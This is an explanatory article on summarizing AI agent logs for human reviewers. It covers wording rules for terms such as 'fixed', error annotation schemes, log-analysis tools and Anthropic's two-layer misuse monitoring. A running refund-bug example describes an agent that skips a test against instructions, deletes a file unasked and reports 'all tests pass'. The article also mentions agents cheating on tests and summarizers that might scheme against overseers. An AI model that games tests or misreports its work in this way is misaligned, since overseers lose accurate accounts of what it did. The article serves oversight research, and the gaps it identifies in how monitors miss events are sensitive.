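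All the forecasters who regularly used "by midday" meant 12:00, but they differed on "by evening". One used it to mean midnight in 80 of 91 cases, while another used it to mean 18:00 in 27 of 34. Forecasters also differed in their use of verbs. For some, "decreasing" seemed to indicate a larger drop in wind speed than "easing". The choice of verb also depended on the neighbouring words and the date of the forecast.

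*Choosing Words to Clearly Describe Data*, an article Reiter wrote for the text-generation software company Arria, reports that readers also disagreed, taking "by evening" to mean 18:00, 21:00 or midnight. If a forecaster warned of heavy winds "by evening" and meant 18:00, an oil-rig crew that took it to mean midnight might plan to unload a supply boat at 21:00.

SumTime-Mousam therefore avoided "by evening" and wrote "by midnight", which nearly everyone understood in the same way. Human forecasters used other phrases more often. In *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of NLG Systems*, Belz and Reiter counted 837 uses of "later" in the human forecasts, 327 of "by late evening" and 184 of "by midnight". A program that copied the most frequent wording would have produced ambiguous forecasts.

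To find out whether readers liked the result, the team took five sets of weather data and one human forecast for each, all by different forecasters. It used the first forecast that each person had written after a set date, so nobody could pick weak examples. For each data set there were also a SumTime text and a hybrid, in which SumTime's wording expressed the human forecaster's content. Just over 70 regular readers of marine forecasts compared pairs of these texts. Reiter gives the results:

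| Question | Preferred the program's text | Preferred the human text | No difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SumTime or human: more appropriate? | 43% | 27% | 30% | 0.021 |
| SumTime or human: more accurate? | 51% | 33% | 15% | 0.011 |
| SumTime or human: easier to read? | 41% | 36% | 23% | above 0.1 |
| Hybrid or human: more appropriate? | 38% | 28% | 34% | above 0.1 |
| Hybrid or human: more accurate? | 45% | 36% | 19% | above 0.1 |
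| Hybrid or human: easier to read? | 51% | 17% | 33% | below 0.0001 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if readers had no real preference. The team had predicted that readers would find SumTime's texts more appropriate and the hybrids easier to read. Because it was testing two predictions, the team required a p-value below 0.025 for each, and both results met that threshold. Reiter does not count the accuracy result as significant, despite its low p-value, because the team had not predicted it.

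The hybrid's readability result is the best evidence on wording, since the hybrid and human texts had the same content. This result reflects all of SumTime's wording, including its grammar, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the time phrases. The study also measured preference, and readers may prefer a text they misunderstand. Belz and Reiter later found a similar preference with different readers. On a scale from 0 to 1, nine people experienced with such forecasts gave the hybrids an average rating of 0.76 and the original human texts 0.64. The 21 people without that experience gave them 0.77 and 0.74.

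### What "fixed" and "verified" should mean

Weather forecasting has its own technical vocabulary, so colleagues of Reiter and Sripada wondered whether ordinary phrases would cause the same trouble. *Human Variation and Lexical Choice* (Reiter and Sripada, 2002) reports a test in which 21 postgraduates and academic staff decided whether each of several people "knows Java", a programming language. All 21 rejected someone who had only heard of Java and accepted someone who could write complex programs. But 13 accepted a person who could write programs only within a single class (one unit of a Java program), and 3 accepted a person who could only make very simple changes to existing code.

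Reviewers probably disagree just as much about "fixed". A developer could check this with a similar questionnaire, asking reviewers whether an agent has fixed a bug if it edited the right line but never ran the test, if the test now passes but another one fails, or if the agent wrote code that recognizes the test and returns the expected answer.

Until someone runs such a study, the safest approach is to tie each word to evidence in the log. The following rules are a proposal based on the SumTime work:

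| Wording | Evidence required | Refund log |
|---|---|---|
| "Tried to fix" | An action aimed at the problem, with no sign that it worked | Supported by events 3 to 6 |
| "Fixed" | The same unchanged test failed before the edit and passed after it | Not supported |
| "Verified" | A check that could have failed was run after the change, and its result supports the claim | Not supported for the refund bug |
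| "All tests pass" | Every original test ran and passed after the last change | Not supported |
| "Reported" | A statement by the agent | Supported by event 12 |

"Tried" usually implies failure. "The agent tried to install a package" would mislead a reader, because the second attempt worked. "Verified" can be ambiguous. "The agent verified the change" could mean that it ran 48 tests or that it read the file again, so it is better to name the check.

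"All tests pass" omits both the skipped test and the fact that the agent deleted backup/refund_old.py after the last run. If other code used that file, some of the 47 tests might fail now. The accurate wording is "47 of 48 tests passed in the last run, before the agent deleted backup/refund_old.py".

Negative statements need evidence as well. test_refund failed the last time it ran, but the agent then installed a package and never ran the test again. There is a small chance that the package solved the problem, so "the agent did not get test_refund to pass" is safer than "the bug is not fixed". An investigator should keep the two statements distinct, though a manager who only wants to know whether work remains can treat them as equivalent.

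Even when the log supports "fixed", a reader may take the word to mean more than a single passing test. Reiter and Sripada suggest adding redundant information to protect against such misunderstandings. People disagree about which objects are red, for example, so "the thin red book" is safer than "the red book". A summary could similarly read "The agent fixed the refund bug: test_refund failed before the edit and passes now". The extra words matter most for people who read only one summary, because those who read hundreds can learn how a program uses its words if it uses them consistently.

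Consistent wording is harder to get from a language model than from SumTime's hand-written rules. A model told to avoid "fixed" may write "resolved" or "addressed" instead, and a reader may wonder whether these mean different degrees of success. A developer can give the model a short list of permitted verbs and have code check each verb it uses against the test results. The text will be repetitive, contrary to the usual advice to vary one's words, but that seems acceptable for the few words on which a decision depends.

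### Wording for uncertainty

A plain statement normally implies that the writer is certain. In *If it may have happened before, it happened, but not necessarily before*, Gatt and Portet therefore argue that a data-to-text program should make uncertainty about times explicit, and they propose a way to calculate it. In one of their examples, robbers enter a bank at 16:00 and stay at most 45 minutes. Someone alerts the police between 16:15 and 16:45, and the police take 30 minutes to arrive. The problem is to decide whether the police could have arrived before the robbers left.

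Strictly, the police could not have arrived before the robbers left, because the robbers left by 16:45 and the police arrived at 16:45 at the earliest. But people know that "30 minutes" in a report may mean 29 or 31. When Gatt and Portet allowed for anything between 28 and 32 minutes, treating values further from 30 as less possible, the possibility that the police arrived first rose to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, though its certainty was still 0.

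To compare such calculations with human judgement, Gatt and Portet gave similar stories to speakers of English, French and Maltese. Participants marked on a slider how certain they were of a statement, then chose the version that best expressed their certainty. The options included the plain statement and versions with "must", "may", "possibly" or "definitely". Gatt and Portet report that the calculations matched people's intuitions well.

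This supports calculating uncertainty from the data. But participants chose words for their own degree of certainty, which doesn't show that readers would infer the same degree from those words. Research on medicines suggests that readers often don't. According to Arria, "common" in European medicine leaflets should describe side effects with a 1–10% chance, but the psychologist Dianne Berry found that many people took it to mean about 50%. Someone who misunderstands it this way might refuse a useful drug.

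Summaries of agent logs should therefore use words like "probably" as little as possible. If there are counts, the summary can give them. "The test failed in 3 of 20 runs" is clearer than "The test occasionally fails". If the answer is clear from the log, the summary shouldn't hedge at all. Event 9 records that the agent skipped a test, so "The agent may have skipped a test" is an understatement.

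When the log leaves a question open, the summary should give the consequence as well as the gap. Suppose a sub-agent's log records an edit at 10:40:03, and the lead agent's log records the final test run at 10:40:05, but the clocks on their two machines can differ by five seconds. "The sub-agent may have edited the file after the tests" is correct, but it leaves the reader to guess how likely that is and why it matters. A more useful version would be:

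> The logs do not show whether the sub-agent edited the file before or after the final test run. It would be safer to run the tests again before accepting the change.

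## Summarizing very long logs in layers

The refund log has only twelve events, but a log of several hundred thousand tokens may not fit into a model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once), and a collection of a thousand logs almost certainly won't. A program can summarize the pieces and then summarize those summaries, update a running summary as it reads, or search the record for evidence on a particular question, and each method tends to lose different facts.

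### Long logs in a single pass

Even a log that fits into the context window may be too long to summarize well. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, a guide by the UK AI Security Institute and other evaluators, that models often struggle with long texts, for instance when counting. They link this to the "lost in the middle" effect, in which models get worse at finding an item as the text around it grows, and advise developers to split long logs into smaller units. But they acknowledge that much of the field's knowledge comes from informal experiments, and list the effect of log length on reliability as an open question.

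The other evidence is indirect. The direct method that Vineis and colleagues tested failed more often on longer logs, but partly because they were using a free plan. *Insights Generator* (Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 test in which the best models scored only 11% at diagnosing errors in single logs from the TRAIL collection. Those models are old now, and the score doesn't show how much of the difficulty came from length.

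A developer could measure the effect by planting the same event, such as the deletion of backup/refund_old.py, at different positions in logs of 50, 500 and 5,000 events. If the summaries mention the deletion less often as the logs get longer, or when it comes in the middle, the developer knows roughly at what length to start splitting logs.

### Summaries of summaries

To report on a week of agent runs, a program might summarize each stretch of a log, then each run, and then the whole week. Suppose that each of these three layers keeps a given fact with probability 0.95, and that the losses are independent. The chance that the fact reaches the final summary is

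0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.86

About one fact in seven disappears, although each layer would look good if tested alone. If a decision depends on ten such facts, the chance that all ten survive is about 21%.

Losses at different layers probably aren't independent, because a fact that looks unimportant at one layer will likely look unimportant at the next. Suppose that 90% of facts always survive, while the other 10% look trivial and survive each layer only half the time. The first layer still keeps 95% of all facts, and about 91% reach the final summary, compared with 86% if losses were independent. But only one in eight of the trivial-looking facts reaches the final summary, and a short delete command among hundreds of routine ones could easily be lost.

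Splitting a log can also hide a fact that depends on two distant entries. If the program cuts the refund log after event 6, the instruction not to change the tests is in one piece and the skipped test is in the other. A model that reads only one piece can't tell that the agent broke the instruction. Repeating the user's instructions at the top of every piece would easily solve this problem, but it wouldn't help with connections that nobody anticipated, such as a password that the agent reads in one piece and sends to a website in another. Manglik and colleagues consider preserving such connections in logs of a million tokens an open problem.

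### Running summaries

A program that updates one summary as it reads can avoid some of these problems. At each step, the model receives the summary so far and the next stretch of the log, so the instruction from event 1 may still be available when the model reads that the agent skipped the test at event 9.

The disadvantage is that the oldest facts have to survive the most updates. If each update keeps a fact with probability 0.95, the fact has a 66% chance of surviving eight updates. Errors can persist too. If the summary wrongly records after event 5 that the agent fixed the bug, later updates no longer include the original entries that would correct it. Because the user's instructions usually come first and matter until the end, the program should store them separately and add them to every update word for word.

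Agents' own software often keeps a running summary too, which is the compaction mentioned earlier in the machine-learning run. *Compaction*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's documentation for its testing software Inspect, describes several methods. One has a model summarize the message history, with a default prompt that asks for an overview of the task, the current state, important discoveries, next steps and other context worth preserving. Another deletes old reasoning first, then old tool results.

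Both methods are designed to help the agent finish its task, so they may leave out information that a reviewer needs. For example, an agent that skipped a test can continue working without a note that it did so. A program that summarizes the run for a reviewer should therefore read the original messages wherever the software has kept them. According to Meridian Labs' *Multi Agent*, the log-analysis tool Inspect Scout lets developers choose between reading everything and reading only the part after the last compaction. The second option takes less processing but would miss any file deletions before that point.

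### Searching for evidence

A reviewer who already knows what to look for may not need a general summary. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had too many logs to read by hand, so it used language models to search them for cases of agents cheating on tests, as its *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes.

Inspect Scout, which the UK AI Security Institute built with the company Meridian Labs, is designed for such searches. The developer writes a question, such as "Did the agent change any tests?", and the tool sends it to a language model with the log. The tool numbers the log's messages, and the model cites those numbers when it explains its answer, so a reviewer can go straight to the evidence. If the log is too long, the tool splits it into segments of up to 80% of the model's context window and asks the same question about each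 one. Searching for breached instructions would then have the same problem as before when the instruction and the breach are in different segments.

One default setting can cause this trouble even in a short log. Meridian Labs' *LLM Scanner* explains that the tool removes system messages before the model reads the log. If the developer's standing instructions forbid changes to the tests, the model won't receive that rule unless someone changes the setting.

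The wording of a search also matters. Dubois and colleagues looked for refusals by searching agents' messages for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". This found a few, but models refused in many other ways. They then had a language model sort each log into one of four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal, and 99.0% of its labels were correct on a validation set of 400 logs. But refusals are fairly easy to recognize, and one researcher could label the validation set alone. The same tool could do much worse at the harder task of judging whether an agent misled its user.

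Dubois and colleagues also found that the model sometimes tried to solve the cybersecurity challenge in the log instead of classifying the log. A summarizing model could make the same mistake, which is a good reason to mark clearly where the log begins and ends and to state in the prompt that the model's job is only to describe it.

Searching only part of a log saves money but can remove the context. *Reading Steps*, from the documentation for Transluce's Docent, another log-analysis tool, shows how to give a model only the last five messages of each log. In the refund log, the last five entries are events 8 to 12, which include the skipped test, the deletion and the closing report, but not the instruction that made skipping the test a breach. The documentation also shows how to select a few messages on either side of an error, which works well if the trouble started with the error.

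The main weakness of search is that it finds only what someone asks about. A user who asks only about the tests won't learn that the agent deleted a file. Searches are better suited to known risks, and a reviewer still needs a general summary for the unexpected ones.

### Anthropic's two-layer monitoring system

In October 2024 Anthropic released a version of its Claude model that could operate a computer. This made work harder for the staff who look for misuse, because a single request to click a button on a website may not show whether the user is testing the site or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes how Anthropic used summaries of summaries to find patterns of misuse across interactions.

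In the lower layer, a model summarizes one interaction, which can be hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images, in a few hundred tokens. The summary has a fixed structure that covers the user's intent, any real-world outcomes, and details such as the languages used.

In the upper layer, a model reads up to hundreds of these summaries, usually all from one user, and writes a usage summary that describes the different kinds of use, analyses possible harms and cites representative interactions. The prompt defines levels of harm, with examples, so that the model can assign a level and the most worrying cases can go to human reviewers. It also includes an instruction to report obviously harmful behaviour that the definitions don't cover. In one case, the model flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, although nobody had listed this behaviour.

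A human reviewer starts with the usage summary. If it seems to show a violation, the reviewer reads the interactions it cites and a random sample of the user's other interactions. The random sample is a sensible precaution because a mistaken summary may cite only the interactions that support it.

To test the lower layer, members of Anthropic's safeguards team compared interaction summaries with the originals. They rated accuracy and completeness as "Yes", "Mostly", "Partially" or "No", and counted the top two as sufficient. They found 96% of the summaries accurate enough to judge harm and 98% complete enough. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the summaries. It is very old now, so current models should do at least as well.

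These are good scores, but they apply to whole summaries and allow minor faults, so they can't replace the 0.95 in the calculation above. They also don't measure the quality of the usage summaries, which Sumers and colleagues say is harder to assess because those summaries contain more abstract inferences. They found the usage summaries "highly reliable indicators of usage patterns" in practice, but give no ratings for them. They adjusted the prompt based on a comparison of the assigned harm levels with the reviewers' judgements, but don't report the resulting scores.

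The review procedure is also much better at catching false alarms than missed cases. Reviewers read the original interactions only when a usage summary suggested a violation. If the upper layer omits the one harmful interaction among a user's 300, its summary won't suggest a violation and nobody will read the originals.

Such losses are unlikely to hide repeated behaviour. If all 300 interactions belong to a click farm and 2% of the summaries are incomplete, about 294 still show what is going on. The random sample is also better at catching common behaviour than rare behaviour. A reviewer who reads 20 of 300 interactions is almost certain to find a harmful one if 90 are harmful, but has only about a 19% chance if three are. (The sample size is invented because Sumers and colleagues don't give theirs.) The design fits Anthropic's purpose, which was mainly to find patterns of misuse. Someone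 who wants to know whether an agent ever deleted customer data has to worry much more about missing a single event.

### How much a short summary can convey

Ratings of completeness don't show whether a reader can use a summary. A small experiment from July 2026 measured this by having a strong language model write summaries for a weaker one. The strong model received 100 example translations from an invented language, worked out the grammar, and described it in a summary of limited length. The weaker model then used the summary to translate 40 new phrases. In a separate test, it judged whether a given translation was correct. Both models had a glossary, so the summary needed to convey only the grammar. The researchers repeated this for 48 languages.

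Gemma-3-12B, a weaker model, translated 43% of the phrases correctly when given a 150-token summary (about 110 words) written by Claude Opus 4.8. It translated 40% correctly when given all 100 examples and no summary, a difference within the margin of error, and 50% when given both. Similarly, a reviewer who has a good summary may still benefit from access to the log.

The summary even worked better than the complete rulebook from which the researchers had generated each language. It still worked better when they cut the rulebook down to the rules that the summary contained, so the advantage came from clearer wording rather than from leaving out confusing exceptions.

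Gemma translated most accurately with summaries of 150 to 200 tokens, depending on which model wrote them, and its accuracy fell by 4 to 8 percentage points with longer ones. The researchers believe the longer summaries were harder to apply because they expressed the same rules in more words. When Gemma only had to check translations, its accuracy levelled off at around 300 tokens and did not fall with longer summaries. An even weaker model, Qwen2.5-7B, couldn't use the summaries to translate at all, but they raised its accuracy at checking from 51% to 64%, where guessing would give 50%. Reviewers of agent logs mostly check work that someone else has done, so the results for checking are probably more relevant to them.

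Doing the task well did not guarantee a good summary. Claude Sonnet 4.6 translated 93% of the phrases correctly when it had the examples, not far behind Opus at 99%. But Sonnet's best summary helped Gemma only about as much as 15 examples would. A developer therefore shouldn't assume that the model that did the work will summarize it best.

When half the examples were also given the wrong word order, Opus often declined to state a rule for word order, while Sonnet kept stating one. This difference matters for layered summaries because if a lower layer turns conflicting evidence into a confident statement, the upper layer receives no sign of the conflict.

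These results may not carry over to agent logs, for two reasons. The 100 examples all followed the same few rules, so a short text could replace them, but many facts in a log, such as the name of a file the agent deleted, can't be worked out from a general rule. The experiment also assumed that the summarizing model was honest, and the researchers say that summaries won't help if the model is scheming against its overseer. This assumption is weakest when the same model is both agent and summarizer, because a model that misleads users in its closing reports may do the same in its summaries.

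### Tools for large collections of logs

Several tools now analyse whole collections of logs, including Inspect Scout, Docent from the research organization Transluce, and Insights Generator, which Manglik and colleagues developed at Scale AI. Automated Information Triage is the method from the ICML keynote described earlier.

| Tool | What it extracts | How it cites evidence | Reported validation |
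|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect Scout | Answers to a set question about each log | Numbered messages in the log | 99.0% of labels correct in the refusal test |
| Docent | Answers, summaries and groups of similar behaviour | Passages in the material that each step read | Fixing a problem it found raised an agent's test score from 68.6% to 78% |
| Insights Generator | Patterns across many runs and how common they are | The runs that show each pattern | Engineers improved an agent more with its report than with a rival tool's |
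| Automated Information Triage | Key decision points and a narrative of each run | Links to the source | Validity of the signals remains an open question |

Docent's score comes from a case in which it found that an agent was trying to use software packages that weren't installed. Transluce's *Analyzing long agent transcripts* reports that adding the packages was enough to raise the score. This is convincing evidence that the finding was correct, but it doesn't show how many other problems Docent missed.

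A typical Docent analysis is a summary of summaries. In an example from Transluce's *Analysis Plans*, the program selects 100 logs, has a model describe any mistakes in each log in one or two sentences, and has another model sort the descriptions into 5 to 10 categories. Anything the first model doesn't describe as a mistake is lost before the sorting begins. The selection can also lose information. If 1% of logs contain a certain behaviour, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of missing it.

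Insights Generator uses samples only to find ideas. Agents called Scouts read a sample of logs and propose patterns, then agents called Investigators test each chosen pattern on every log in the collection. The system found, for example, that in 94 of 112 failed runs that used the programming language Python, the code ran without errors but implemented the wrong mathematical model. Someone who read only one of these logs might mistake this recurring problem for an isolated slip. The system can still miss a behaviour that never appears in the Scouts' samples, because the Investigators test only what the Scouts propose.

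Manglik and colleagues tested whether the reports were useful by giving 12 professional software engineers an hour and a half to improve a spreadsheet agent. Six received a report from Insights Generator and six received one from a simpler system of coding agents, without knowing which system had produced it. The unmodified agent solved 27.0% of new tasks. After the engineers' changes, it solved an average of 57.4% in the Insights Generator group and 43.2% in the other group.

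This suggests that the report from Insights Generator was better than the competing report, although the groups were small and everyone in a group read the same report. No group worked without a report, so the result doesn't show that the report caused the whole gain of 30.4 points. In an automated version of the test from the same paper, a coding agent improved the spreadsheet agent. Without a report or access to the logs, it raised the share of solved tasks from a little over 40% to 78%, compared with 84% when it had reports from Insights Generator. Most of the gain in that version therefore didn't depend on summaries.

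Thorough analysis can be expensive. On longer logs from professional tasks with many documents, Insights Generator cost about $174 per round when Manglik and colleagues set no spending limit. With limits of $10 or $25, it spent the money on Scouts and never tested patterns on the whole collection. Readers of such a report should check whether a stated pattern comes from all the logs or only a sample.

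### Keeping the evidence attached

Citations become harder to maintain with every layer. Transluce's *Docent Agent* warns that each step of an analysis can cite only the material it received directly, not the sources that earlier steps cited. In the example with 100 logs, the model that sorts the mistakes can cite the short descriptions but not the messages they are based on. A reviewer who wants the original evidence has to go back through the steps, which Docent keeps visible for this purpose.

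The display may also help readers catch mistakes in the analysis. Transluce's *Introducing Analysis Plans* (2026) notes that a coding agent asked to analyse logs may misread the data or pick examples that fit a misleading story, and that neither mistake is apparent in the final report. A citation to a real log wouldn't reveal selective use of examples, but the query that selected the logs might.

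A developer can also have code pass the pointers from each layer to the next. If a lower-level summary stores each event with its position in the log, the model writing the next layer only needs to name the events it used, and code can attach the positions. Short event labels are best because models tend to make mistakes when copying long random identifiers. Manglik and colleagues saw fewer invented references after switching to short labels.

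The same approach can protect the items on a must-report list. When code finds a deleted file or a skipped test in the original log, it can copy the finding directly into the final report, so that no model gets a chance to drop it on the way. For a week of 1,000 runs, the top of the report might read:

> Agents deleted files without being asked in 3 of 1,000 runs (runs 112, 408 and 731). The program could not check 6 other runs because their logs were incomplete.

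## Kinds of error in summaries and how human annotators find them

A pointer lets a reader check one statement in one summary, but a developer also needs to know how often a summarizing program makes mistakes and what kinds it makes. The most reliable way to find out is to have several people check a sample of its texts word by word. Data-to-text researchers developed a careful method for this using basketball reports. Medical researchers have also counted omissions in generated texts and graded how much harm each error could do, which matters at least as much for agent logs.

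### Thomson and Reiter's six categories

Thomson and Reiter (2020), in *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems*, had annotators mark every incorrect span (a stretch of words) and put it in one of six categories. The first five examples below come from a story they assembled to illustrate the scheme. The last comes from a larger collection that Thomson and Reiter (2021) annotated the same way in *Generation Challenges*.

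| Category | Example | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | The Grizzlies led the first half "59-42" | The score was 46–52 |
| Wrong name (including places, teams and days) | The teams played on Monday | They played on Wednesday |
| Wrong word | The Grizzlies "out-scored" the Suns in the first half | The Suns scored more |
| Misleading context | "Isaiah Thomas added 15 points", just after a sentence about the Grizzlies | Thomas played for the Suns |
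| Not checkable | Thomas "is averaging 19 points on the season so far" | The sources gave no running average |
| Other | "run with the first - round win of the season" | The phrase makes no sense |

Thomson and Reiter kept the categories simple because some annotators in their pilot studies struggled with more linguistic ones, such as "incorrect referring expression". They also considered a category for nonsense, after one system wrote of a "commanding Game 1 loss" that gave the Suns a 118–0 record, but found it too hard to define.

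Annotators judged whether each statement was true, even if the system had no data to support it. A correct guess about a team's next opponent, for example, did not count as an error. Thomson and Reiter thought this approach was closer to what users want, and it let annotators rely on what they already knew about basketball.

For agent logs, the log is usually a better standard. In the refund example, the statement "No other code used the deleted file" may be true, but the log contains no evidence for it, and the reviewer may have no other way to check it. A program that guesses correctly in one summary may well guess wrongly in the next.

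### How the annotators worked

Thomson and Reiter recruited annotators on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. To qualify, candidates had to annotate a text whose errors the researchers already knew and find at least 70% of those errors. Of the 18 people who tried, ten made no effort, four failed, and four passed. Three of those who passed annotated all 21 stories in the main study. They received $8 per story, and each story took about 25 minutes to annotate.

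Screening doesn't always produce such good annotators. Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) also screened crowdworkers, but judged only 45.3% of their annotations correct. Thomson and Reiter suggest hiring annotators directly for specialized subjects such as medicine. That is probably also best for coding logs, since an annotator has to know, for example, that a skipped test can't fail.

Annotators can often correct an error in more than one way. Suppose a report credits Lou Williams with 30 points and 6 rebounds, but those figures were Solomon Hill's, and Williams had 14 points and 1 rebound. An annotator could change both numbers or only the name. The rule is to make as few corrections as possible, so this counts as one wrong name. The 2021 version adds an order of preference among error types: name, number, word, context, other, not checkable.

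This rule can be hard to follow. One system invented a Raptors player called "Dwyane Dragic". Two annotators changed the name to Goran Dragic, who played for the other team, and made seven corrections in total. The third changed it to Lou Williams and made nine. To apply the rule, the third annotator would have had to think of the other solution and count its corrections too.

Thomson and Reiter then combined the three sets of annotations by hand. They ignored trivial differences, such as whether a span included "the", and corrected annotations that broke the guidelines. Where annotators still disagreed, the majority decided.

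### What the annotators found and missed

The 21 stories averaged 289 words and contained 418 errors, or about 20 each.

| Category | Errors | All three annotators agreed | One annotator marked nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | 184 | 124 | 42 |
| Wrong name | 105 | 75 | 21 |
| Wrong word | 80 | 29 | 27 |
| Misleading context | 19 | 7 | 9 |
| Not checkable | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Other | 3 | 1 | 2 |
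| No majority | 21 | 0 | 14 |

Annotators' agreement on the type of error was 0.79 on Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. This is high for such detailed work, although correcting the annotations that broke the guidelines probably raised it.

The annotators disagreed about 181 of the 418 errors. In 117 of these cases, one annotator had marked no error. Thomson and Reiter looked at such cases and concluded that most were real errors the annotator had missed.

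One annotator isn't enough, because each one misses some errors. If all 117 blanks were misses, and annotators missed errors independently and at the same rate, each of them missed about 11%. The majority rule would then have discarded about 15 more errors that only one person found. For summaries that could lead to serious harm, it would be safer to re-examine any error that a single annotator marks.

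Annotators also seem to miss subtle errors more often. One of the three annotators marked nothing for 23% of the wrong numbers, but for 9 of the 19 cases (47%) of misleading context. In the 2021 collection, the newest of three systems made fewer number errors per text than the other two (5.5, compared with 7.9 and 10.4) but more context errors (1.7, compared with 0.6 and 0.3). If newer systems mostly avoid the obvious errors, the remaining ones will be harder for people to find.

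Words with loose meanings caused disagreements too. Some annotators took "frontcourt" to mean three players and others two. Thomson and Reiter tried a glossary, but it didn't always help, because people who think they know a word may not look it up. For agent logs, it may work better to discuss words like "fixed" with annotators, using examples, before they begin.

Thomson and Reiter think sports stories would need fewer than one error per story to be usable, but medical reports used for clinical decisions would need fewer than 0.001 per report. Human annotation can't realistically confirm a rate that low. Even if annotators found no errors, they would have to check about 3,000 texts before a developer could be 95% confident that the rate was below one in 1,000. Thomson and Reiter's method cost $30 per text, so checking that many would cost about $90,000.

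### The shorter scheme for language models

Many studies of language models now use a four-category error scheme from *Beyond Reference-Based Metrics* (Kasner and Dušek, 2024). Kasner and Dušek adapted Thomson and Reiter's categories, merging wrong numbers, names and words into one to keep the task manageable. They illustrate the scheme with a short text about a phone. The data list three colours and a display of 320 by 240 pixels.

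| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Incorrect | The phone has a "320x320 display" |
| Not checkable | The phone "is produced in Finland" |
| Misleading | The phone "is available in black color", with no mention of blue or grey |
| Other | A remark that the data seem to be incomplete |

Merging the categories hides information that a developer needs to fix the program. Suppose one summarizing program often gets test counts wrong and another often names the wrong file. With the shorter scheme, annotators would label both errors as incorrect statements. But the first developer could use code to copy the counts from the test output, while the second would have to find out why the program confuses files.

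In Thomson and Reiter's data, the merger would have settled only 33 of the 181 disagreements and perhaps a few of the cases without a majority. It would not have reduced the number of errors that annotators missed.

A bigger problem is that people don't agree on what "misleading" means. Three researchers annotated 240 texts for Song and colleagues, who used Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance) to compare the average number of errors each annotator found per system. Agreement was 0.81 for incorrect facts and 0.50 for uncheckable ones, but −0.07 for misleading ones. A developer can't learn much from a count of misleading statements if experts agree on it no better than chance.

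Thomson and Reiter's context category is narrower. In 50 of the 51 context errors in the 2021 training data, the text gave a wrong impression about a player, most often about which team he played for. Annotators can look for something that specific, which suggests dividing "misleading" into several well-defined categories for agent logs.

### Current error rates

The figure of 20 errors per basketball story is far out of date. In Kasner and Dušek's test, small open models made more than eight errors per weather forecast. When Song and colleagues gave the same weather data to GPT-4.1, an LLM judge found 0.76 errors per forecast. On the other four kinds of data, GPT-4.1's average ranged from 0.12 errors per text for short descriptions of people and places to 1.05 for descriptions of phones. The two studies used different judges, so the comparison is rough, but the improvement is too large to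 be explained by the change of judge. Current models should do better than GPT-4.1.

*Finding Errors in LLM Outputs*, a set of slides from ÚFAL, an institute at Charles University, also notes that newer models make fewer errors but that results are worse in languages other than English. The type of error has changed too. *Differences in Semantic Errors Made by Different Types of Data-to-text Systems* (Huidrom, Belz and Lorandi, 2024) found that systems based on language models particularly needed to reduce superfluous content. The hand-checked comparison described earlier showed the same pattern.

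Error rates from different studies are hard to compare. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a 2026 checklist for reporting studies of medical summaries, cites published hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. Differences in models and tasks probably explain much of this range, but differences in what the researchers counted may also contribute.

### Why span marking misses omissions

Annotators can't mark a fact that the text leaves out. Kasner and colleagues acknowledge that span annotation is poorly suited to omissions, and Song and colleagues explicitly told their LLM judge not to count them. An empty summary would therefore get a perfect score. Song and colleagues separately measured how much of the data each text covered, to make sure that their models weren't reducing errors simply by writing less.

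To find omissions, annotators have to start from the source. In *Faithful Low-Resource Data-to-Text Generation through Cycle Training* (Wang, Collins and colleagues, 2023), two experts checked whether the text tried to express each fact in the input. They agreed better on omissions (kappa 0.85) than on factual errors (0.74) or hallucinations (0.69). Span marking can miss many omissions. On WebNLG, a dataset of small sets of facts, one model made no factual errors in the sample but left out about 10% of the facts.

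The experts probably agreed so well because the task was simple. Each text had at most ten facts to express and was supposed to include them all. A summary of an agent log should leave out nearly everything in the log, so annotators first have to decide which events the reader needs.

### How doctors count and grade errors

Doctors face the same difficulty with AI scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and write the clinical note. Much of what people say doesn't belong in the note. Two 2025 studies tested commercial scribes on recordings of simulated consultations, and in both, most errors were omissions.

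Draper, Cox and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, compared notes from seven AI scribes with transcripts of eight consultations. Four doctors rated each error's severity from 1 (not relevant) to 5 (fatal), and the researchers averaged the doctors' ratings. In the table, severe errors are those with an average rating of at least 4.

| Type of error | Share of all errors | Share of this type that was severe |
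|---|---|---|
| Omission, such as a missing medication | 83.8% | 5.3% |
| Factual inaccuracy, such as pain in the wrong part of the body | 8.3% | 17.6% |
| Hallucination, such as an invented diagnosis | 7.8% | 18.8% |

A hallucination was more than three times as likely to be severe as an omission. But omissions were so common that they made up 60% of severe errors, and eliminating every hallucination would still leave most of the severe errors.

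Draper and colleagues also combined the ratings into an Impact Score. In one version, each error contributes its average severity w. The other gives much more weight to serious errors:

impact = eʷ − e

An error rated 2 (negligible) scores 4.67 and a fatal one scores about 146, so one fatal error counts as much as 31 negligible ones. The weights are a judgement, since nobody has measured how much worse a fatal error is, but they prevent many negligible errors from outweighing a fatal one.

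Averaging the ratings first can weaken this protection. Suppose three doctors rate an error 2 and the fourth rates it 5. The average is 2.75, which gives an impact of 13. Calculating the impact for each doctor and then averaging would give 40. The second method gives more weight to a danger that only one doctor notices.

In *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, Anderson, Mohan and colleagues (2025) made omissions easier to count by using lists of what each note should contain. Two clinical experts had already listed the key elements for each of 14 consultations, and graders checked whether the notes from five digital scribes included each element correctly. On average, the scribes omitted 26.3% of the elements or got them wrong, and about three quarters of these errors were omissions.

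Two clinicians rated the potential harm of each error and found an average of three errors per note that could cause moderate or severe harm. Two scribes left out a pregnant patient's aspirin allergy. The only error the clinicians thought could be fatal involved a patient with pneumonia and sepsis. The doctor had ordered immediate admission and antibiotics, but according to the note, admission would be considered.

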